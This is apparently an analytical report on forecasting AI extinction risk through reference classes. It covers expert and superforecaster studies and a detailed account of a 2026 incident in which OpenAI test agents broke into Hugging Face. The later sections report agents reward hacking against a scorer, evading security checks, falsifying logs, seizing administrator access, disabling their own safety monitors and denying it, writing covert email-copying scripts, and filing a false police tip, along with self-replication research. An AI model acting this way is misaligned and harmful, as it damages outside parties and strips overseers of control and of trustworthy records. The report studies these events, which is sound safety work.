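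Narayanan and Kapoor go furthest, denying that AI extinction has any reference class. Freitas-Groff answers that the arrival of superhuman AI fits "at least loosely" into several. Both can be right, because AI may fit these classes too loosely to help anyone make a decision. Suppose a government would pay for a precaution only if the risk of extinction exceeded 1 in 1,000. Every arithmetic mean in the table of weights exceeds that threshold, but three of the five geometric means do not. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strong here, because the decision depends on a choice of average that has nothing to do with AI. It is weaker when reference classes are used to rebut the claim that the risk is too small to think about. That claim requires confidence that AI resembles asteroids much more than it resembles early humans or even earlier inventions, and nobody has shown that it does.

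### What others have done since

Later writers have mostly used one part of the method at a time. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the essay that lists successful conquests, matches risks from AI to historical cases much as Steinhardt did.

Other work focuses on the curves used to extrapolate beyond the worst event on record. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, continues a series that fitted 111 types of distribution to yearly war deaths since 1816, and did the same for terrorism deaths. The earlier posts found "astronomically low" annual chances of extinction. The newer one repeats the analysis with conflicts from 1400 to 2000 and also fits Pareto curves to the most extreme years. Steinhardt's 1/*r* rule is a Pareto curve with an exponent of 1, and it implied a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction per year. Most other distributions fall much faster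 beyond the data, so the choice of curve can matter even more than the choice between arithmetic and geometric means.

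## Superforecasters and AI experts who started from different classes

Steinhardt and Freitas-Groff each chose and weighed their classes alone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that includes Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked a group of AI experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance of various disasters by 2100, and rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on political questions that resolved within two years.

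The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave a 12 percent chance that AI would cause one and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13 and 0.38 percent. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and disease, but the gap was much wider for AI, and neither group persuaded the other.

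Some readers blamed the format for the gap between the two groups. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly met the arguments about extinction before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other topics was too little time to absorb them. Others thought the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them. If either explanation were right, more contact between the groups should have narrowed the gap.

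### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned forecasters

FRI tested this in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament (nine superforecasters and two domain experts), who had all put the chance of extinction through AI below 1 percent, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field.

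The study lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics first read a set of essays on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant spoke one-to-one by video with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 such questions, and FRI collected quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four.

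At the end, FRI asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants and the sceptics each described the other side's case much as that side did. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the disagreement, though people can summarise an argument without understanding it well.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. This is much stricter than the usual meaning of existential risk, and would exclude a takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous.

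| Outcome | Sceptics' median | Concerned median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% | 250 |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% | 170 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| AI causes extinction intentionally by 2100 | 0.02% | 12% | 600 |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally by 2100 | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |
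| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 17 |
| Any of six bad outcomes within a thousand years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts during the study and none raised theirs, mainly for reasons other than the debate. Three cited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and was the only participant in the study to attribute a lower forecast to a better base rate.

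The table also shows that the two sides differ most over AI systems causing extinction on their own initiative, where the ratio between the medians is 600. The ratio is 17 for people deliberately using AI to cause extinction, which makes AI a weapon. The sceptics gave their highest extinction figure to human misuse, and the concerned gave theirs to AI acting intentionally. A dispute about how powerful AI will become would probably have widened both gaps by similar amounts, so the two sides seem to disagree more about whether AI belongs with tools or with agents.

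### Agreement over a thousand years

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, summarised the last row in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) by saying that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. That is accurate, but the sceptics and the concerned group reach similar totals partly by expecting different disasters. The six bad outcomes are three kinds of extinction, the loss of half the population, and two kinds of collapse in well-being, which means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (The median country was Bolivia in 2020 to 2022, at about 5.7.) The sceptics gave a 4 percent chance to a collapse in well-being through misuse by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure.

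The two groups also expect bad outcomes at different times. The concerned put 35 percent on a bad outcome before 2100, 3 percent on the following century and 1 percent on the rest of the millennium. The sceptics' medians for the same periods were 7.6, 12 and 20 percent. These add up to about 40 percent, but the sceptics' median for the whole period was 30 percent. The totals can differ because the median for each period can come from a different person.

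The gap in timing was widest on a question about control. FRI asked when AI would have as much power relative to humans as humans had relative to other species in 2023. The concerned median was 2045 and the sceptical median was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". This is close to asking when a takeover would happen, though some participants said they wouldn't necessarily consider it a bad outcome.

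### A slow world or a cleverer species

The groups gave similar odds that powerful AI would arrive but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100, and the median concerned forecaster gave 88 percent.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute this to the groups' different starting points. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. They pointed out that companies take years to adopt new technology, that robots lag behind software, and that people might decide not to deploy the strongest systems, which the median sceptic thought 20 percent likely. Several expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent and to affect the world much as the internet has. The concerned group compared AI to the arrival of a more intelligent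 species, so they started from the losses of large mammals that followed the spread of humans.

The forecasts of economic growth show most clearly how fast each group expected the world to change. FRI asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any one year by 2070. The median probability was 43 percent in the concerned group and 2 percent in the sceptical group, and every concerned participant gave a higher probability than any sceptic.

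Some sceptics started from another class, past predictions. One cited Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, as a frightening theory that had little to do with what happened. The base rate for this class would be the share of alarming theoretical arguments that come true. Nobody in the study calculated it, and doing so would be hard because a warning that people act on may look like a false alarm afterwards. Y2K may be such a warning, since programmers spent years repairing software before 2000.

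Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and so bore the burden of proof. Sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone, when humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned participants thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

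Freitas-Groff recommended updating with odds, which show how much evidence a forecaster needs to move from one probability to another. A person who starts at 0.12 percent has odds of about 1 to 830. To reach 20 percent, or 1 to 4, they need evidence that is about 200 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who starts at 50 percent, the raw rate for large mammals, can come down to 20 percent with evidence that is only four times as likely if AI won't cause a catastrophe as if it will. The two could judge every argument in the same way and still reach very different forecasts.

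A participant whom the report calls Teshi (all the names are aliases) described the same split in terms of steps. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong before humanity dies out and multiplies their probabilities, so four steps at 50 percent each give extinction a 6 percent chance. A concerned forecaster lists the things that must go right, and the same numbers give survival a 6 percent chance. Each calculation assumes that the outcome at the end of the list requires every step, while the other outcome happens by default. Both also treat the steps as independent, which makes the outcome at the end of the list look too unlikely. An AI system that can deceive its developers is probably also better than most at acquiring resources, and a society careful enough to solve one safety problem is likelier to solve the next.

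The sceptics seem to have taken on more of the burden of proof than they acknowledged. If the risk is a weighted average over classes, a forecast of 0.12 percent allows a weight of at most about 1 in 400 on the raw rate for large mammals. Freitas-Groff's lower figure of 6.25 percent, which averages over the great apes, allows at most about 1 in 50. Either limit requires the sceptics to be very confident that AI doesn't resemble a new intelligent species. Wesley, a concerned participant, similarly wrote that the variety of classes should at least cast doubt on extremely confident starting points.

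A sceptic can reply that the question only ran to 2100, and that the mammals took far longer than that to die out. The weight the mammal extinctions deserve therefore also depends on speed, as it did for Freitas-Groff, and the concerned group expected AI to speed up its own development.

The groups also argued about whether AI would want to kill anyone. Blake, a sceptic, said that people kill cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every one on Earth. The concerned group answered that AI could cause extinction without aiming for it. Teshi expected a much more capable AI to shape the planet as humans do now, with other mammals having little say. The fate of the large mammals supports Teshi's view, though cockroaches and mice have done very well alongside people, which supports Blake's.

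### A test of whether AI can survive on its own

The study's main practical aim was to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. The best one concerned METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for replicating without help, acquire resources, and evade attempts to shut them down outside a controlled setting. FRI paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, and this question was the most useful for 49 of the 121 pairs. The next best was the most useful for seven.

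The test suits this dispute because it concerns abilities that organisms and rivals have and reactors lack. The sceptics didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive but said that demonstrations would shift their views. Kim, for example, would have raised a forecast from 0.02 percent to 5 percent after a positive result, because a single mistake might then release an "AGI virus" that nobody could detect or hunt down. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work.) A positive result would therefore have moved AI from the tool class to the organism class for Kim.

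Even so, the question closes only about 5 percent of the gap. FRI's example is a typical pair, Blake and Yael, who started at 0.2 and 22.9 percent.

| | Chance of a positive result | Forecast if positive | Forecast if negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap | | 30.3 points | 19.2 points |

A positive result would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would, while a negative result would narrow it. FRI took the geometric mean of their odds, which gives a 22 percent chance of a positive result. The expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, compared with 22.7 before. On FRI's own logarithmic measure, the reduction is 5.35 percent.

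The gap can't be expected to shrink much, because a consistent forecaster's possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. Yael's two forecasts average to 22.9 percent at Yael's own odds. The expected gap falls only because the combined chance of a positive result is lower than Yael's, which makes the reassuring outcome likelier than Yael thought. The same rule limits the sceptics. Someone at 0.1 percent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of rising to 1 percent, because a one-in-ten chance of 1 percent already contributes 0.1 percent to the average.

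Some participants would also have reacted strongly, despite the small figure. The median sceptic gave a positive result a 1 percent chance but would have raised their forecast from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. The concerned median would have been 25 percent either way, so the ratio between the groups would have fallen from 250 to 25, although the gap in percentage points would barely have changed.

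The concerned participants disagreed about what a positive result would mean. Five would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points. Ume would have cut a forecast of 60 percent to 3 percent, reasoning that a dangerous system would hide such abilities, so one that displayed them in a test would probably be safe. That seems far too large a change, because a system may also display an ability when it doesn't know anyone is watching or sees no reason to hide it.

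The wording also leaves the judges a lot of discretion. An AI system could "evade deactivation" by renting servers from several companies, so that some copies keep running if one company shuts it off. Breaking into secure data centres and running there undetected would be much harder, especially for a model that needs specialised hardware. One sceptic expected that METR might find all three abilities in a barely adequate form. Whether the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 showed these abilities therefore depends on how strong an ability must be to count, as well as on what the agents did.

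Other questions affected only one side's estimates. If at least three of five named safety researchers, including Richard Ngo, said that their estimate of the risk had halved, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group gave most weight to people who already reasoned as it did, so the groups disagreed partly about whose judgement counts as evidence.

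### Who took part and who paid

With 11 people on each side, one or two people changing their minds can move a group's median. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the rankings of many questions would not hold up after accounting for chance. The final forecasts varied widely within each group, from 0.0001 to 2 percent among the sceptics and from 2.4 to 55 percent among the concerned.

The groups also don't represent superforecasters and AI experts in general, because FRI chose people who disagreed strongly to study their disagreement. The median expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction at 3 percent, far below the concerned group's 20 percent for a similar outcome. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, about three times the sceptics' final figure. The tournament is a better starting point for learning what experts think.

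Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily on reducing AI risk, paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved the concerned participants. Its researchers would also have judged whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The concerned group is therefore a sample of one intellectual community, whose members may share a reference class because they have read the same essays. Other experts may worry about AI for different reasons. The superforecasters came from FRI's own tournament, and none of this suggests that anyone altered the results.

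Participants' forecasts of what would change their minds are the least reliable part of the study. FRI asked the concerned group twice how they would react if AI caused two escalating disasters, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage and the second ten times worse. Their median forecast of existential catastrophe was 37 percent after about ten minutes' thought and 17 percent after about an hour, which was below their forecast without any such disasters. Participants also said that new regulations would hardly change their estimates, but several lowered theirs when governments began to pay attention to AI.

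A version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Publication there gives the work more standing but doesn't make the sample larger.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament also asked about near-term AI progress, and some of those questions now have answers. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, five years earlier than the experts expected and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did.

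According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had also badly underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to the benchmark results that occurred. Their starting assumption that the world changes slowly had served them poorly in forecasting AI's abilities.

The sceptics misjudged the speed of AI progress, but it is less clear how that affects their forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2023 study, most sceptics said that better AI would hardly change their estimates. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12 percent whether or not AI learned to write 10,000 lines of code without a bug. They said the risk depended more on whether AI would seek power and whether people could stop it.

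That defence covers only part of their case. Several sceptics also argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous, and their medians put most of the risk of a bad outcome after that date. If the abilities they expected late in the century arrive in the 2030s, some of the 12 percent they gave to the following century should move into this one. The sceptics could still hold that companies and governments will adopt AI slowly, but they should be less sure of their 0.12 percent.

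FRI has since set up a panel of experts that it surveys repeatedly. In 2025 it asked them to choose between slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. They could not answer "none of these", so some who chose the slow scenario may have expected even less progress.

In the survey of April and May 2026, the median panellist gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed (FRI, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Superforecasters had predicted a later date than experts on the Olympiad question, but here they predicted a slightly earlier one. The two questions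 differ and the people may too, so this is weak evidence that superforecasters have changed their approach.

Both dates may be too late. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, FRI concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Most of the questions from the 2023 study resolve in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust the 2100 forecasts of a group that does better on them.

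## The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by AI agents

Several sceptics in the 2023 study said a demonstration would persuade them more than an argument. In July 2026, without being asked to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. The intrusion is the most detailed evidence so far of which of the four properties AI agents already have.

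On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the intrusion, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices analysing about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. They work for two AI safety groups, Wijk and Cotra for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.

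### Six days in July

ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards that its customers' models have. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from the internet and from one another. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

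Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On 8 July, stuck agents began leaving messages for others on a shared internal service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about ways to cheat.

On 10 July an agent posted working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. The next day agents began running their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from one compromised process to administrator-level access in several parts of its network. About 700 agents took part, running code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging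 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Around 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. It reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, still without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

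On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. The staff began stopping the test within six hours. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same intruder. OpenAI had shut down the research model by 25 July.

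### Why they attacked

The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend) and thinks the agents were looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a way to calculate the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way.

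Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 of them and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and the solutions or records for about 30. These figures are rough, because nobody checked the classifications closely. The classifications were also made by GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The scorer is still a plausible main motive, because an agent that only wanted answers had little reason to keep going once it could calculate them.

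OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check that the agents expected. It never examined how an agent got its answer, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) claim that the AI didn't know it was hacking. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one reasoned that it should continue anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Fortune also quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That fits the transcripts better, since at least one agent chose not to reboot or delete the company's machines.

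### Autonomy and goals

Nobody directed the agents' steps during the attack, and many of the agents ran for several days. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. But people had launched every agent, set its task and limited how long it could run. OpenAI also supplied nearly all the computing power, and the agents stopped when it ended the runs.

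The agents were clearly goal-directed. When Hugging Face rejected their requests as coming from bots, they looked for other ways in. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. But their aims all came from the test, and neither report describes a wish for money, freedom or power for its own sake.

The goal did become broader than each agent's own score. Some agents ran experiments that would almost certainly ruin their own tasks, so that others could learn from the result. One agent still had most of its time left when others pressed it to do this, and it concluded "Sacrifice rational". It also believed it had already spoiled its own chances, which makes the sacrifice smaller. OpenAI suspects that training agents to work in teams taught them to help others even where no team was supposed to exist.

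It is still unclear how far the agents would have gone. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That question was outside the scope of the investigation of this incident.

### Replication

OpenAI's report does not describe any agent copying its own model to another machine. The number of agents grew during the attack because OpenAI launched more of them on 10 and 11 July.

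*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), directly tests four parts of replication: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new computers and staying there. The five models tested could write self-spreading programs and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

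AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks a simplified version of this skill. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. But AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble getting into new computers and keeping access. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

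A newer experiment by the research group Palisade got further. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models broke into other machines and installed copies of themselves there. Live in the Future reports that success rose from 6 to 81 percent. The agents had explicit instructions to replicate, and the target machines had suitable hardware and no intrusion-prevention systems. Palisade's simulator gives an upper limit of 13,000 copies of one model in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Whether such an outbreak would last depends on its reproduction number, which the experiment couldn't measure because nobody was removing copies.

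Evidence about what models do unprompted has also changed. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites tests in which models moved other models' weights to another server to prevent their deletion, but judges that agents can't replicate entirely on their own with publicly available techniques. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It found two relevant studies with conflicting results, and neither tested the whole process from acquiring resources to evading detection.

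The July attack weakens one of AISI's reassurances. The agents broke into a real company's computers and kept some access for about two days, so agents have now done both outside the laboratory. They did not show that they could take their weights with them or find enough hardware to run a large model. The attack therefore supports a fairly clear yes to FRI's question about replication, resources and shutdown only for resources.

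### Planning around opponents

Some of the agents' behaviour was strategic. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, others introduced cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. Agents evaded automatic security checks at both companies, and some gave malicious uploads innocent descriptions.

The agents also tried to falsify their own records, and the reports conflict about how well this worked. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found fake entries in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7 percent, where the record showed one command and the computer had done something else. All of these were small, obvious tests, so the two reports may be describing different logs. The conflict matters because OpenAI plans to rely on such records to catch the next incident.

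The agents rarely took people into account in their plans. Their deception was mostly aimed at the imaginary scorer, and scans for attempts to fool humans found only a few weak cases. When Hugging Face revoked one agent's stolen credentials, the agent mistook the error for a sign that the server was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

| Case | Autonomy | Goal-directedness | Replication | Strategic adaptation |
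|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | yes | yes | no | in part |

### A fault that engineers can fix

Neither investigation placed the incident in a reference class, so the comparisons below are this report's own unless a source is named. The tool class explains how the attack began, because OpenAI had given the agents impossible tasks, let them share a service and left its usual monitoring off.

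A forecaster who started from this class would have expected warnings beforehand, an investigation afterwards and fewer incidents once engineers made repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator control of it.

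After that crash, OpenAI rebuilt the service on 6 July and blocked the route the agents had used, but the agents found another way to the internet less than two days later. Unlike a reactor or an aircraft, they were looking for new weaknesses.

OpenAI has since promised stricter isolation and round-the-clock monitoring of what its agents write as they reason. It says that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, and that the version of the system its customers use reduces the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI tested these safeguards on behaviour it already knew about.

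Later incidents suggest the problem is wider than one badly designed test. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* describes two cases from ordinary coding work in October. One agent, told not to send chat messages, switched off alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code and then denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that in November the company disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient.

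Other developers have the same trouble. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form against instructions and used a flaw in a state website to get data without paying, according to Cross (2026) in *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*. Impossible hacking puzzles can't explain the false murder tip, but Anthropic's agents, like those in the July attack, took actions against outsiders that nobody had authorised.

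These cases don't prove that incidents are becoming more frequent. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Companies find more incidents when they search harder, and nobody has published how many agent runs the episodes came from.

One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the intrusion "a major warning shot" that might be the last. A warning shot would count as a near miss in the tool class.

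### Something that spread

The organism class better explains the speed of the attack. Around 20 percent of the agents on the message board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files, and within hours over 90 percent were. Techniques and habits multiplied as each agent copied what it saw others do, though the agents themselves didn't multiply. For example, two agents separately came up with the idea of personal mailboxes, and later agents imitated them.

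The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted as exposed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if there were 20,000, only 3.5 percent joined. Among the 1,200 that used the board, the share is 58 percent, and among the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack, it is over 90 percent. All three are correct base rates, but they come from one event, and the agents were not independent trials because they had similar tasks, were mostly copies of one model and read the same messages.

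The comparison with pathogens also led to the correct expectation that the intrusion could resume after a clean-up, since pathogens can survive in a reservoir. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access.

Training seems to have selected for agents that probed forbidden parts of their environment before the test began. OpenAI found that agents did this more often as training went on, because it sometimes earned a reward. The behaviour spread within one company's training run without the people in charge noticing, whereas Hendrycks expected competition between companies to spread such behaviour.

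A forecaster who started from organisms would have been wrong about how the intrusion ended. A population of rats or viruses replaces its losses, but when most of the agents stopped on 12 July, the survivors had no way to restart them.

### A coordinated opponent

OpenAI itself makes part of this comparison, writing that the agents behaved like the groups that carry out coordinated cyberattacks. The agents divided the attack into specialised jobs and could post a hold or a veto to protect shared equipment. One long-running agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that originated with that agent.

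In the Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell describes the episode as a "significant loss of control" because, he says, the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. OpenAI's report confirms that they gained administrator access there but doesn't state how much of it was affected. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, doing most of the work in a few hours on 20 July.

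The attack also bears on whether AI systems would form one side. Matthew Barnett expected that they would not, because their interests would differ. Agents running on two models cooperated within days of their launch, and Wijk and colleagues noticed none that pursued only its own task and left the work to others. But both models came from OpenAI and the agents were taking the same test, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether systems from rival companies would unite.

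The agents took control of servers to search them for clues about a test, and many gave up when they found none. They showed little patience and did little to hide from the defenders or to keep what they had taken. A forecaster who expected an opponent like Pizarro would have looked for all three behaviours.

### What fits no class

The attacking agents considered the ethics of each step in writing and then mostly ignored their own conclusions, which did not happen in any accident, infestation or war in the earlier sections. Two agents were using a computer that agents had broken into when one asked the others for permission to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. The second vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

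The agents' understanding of each other is also new. They understood cryptic messages from strangers immediately, perhaps because most of them were copies of the same model. The Spaniards needed interpreters and weeks of fighting and talks before the Tlaxcalans joined them, whereas many agents joined the attack soon after finding the board. The closest parallel may be the Argentine ant, an invasive species whose separate nests cooperate instead of fighting, although the agents also wrote down plans for one another, which ants don't do.

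The agents' silence is stranger still, because in a human conspiracy of 700 people, somebody usually goes to the authorities. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found that between three and six agents thought of alerting a person, but none tried.
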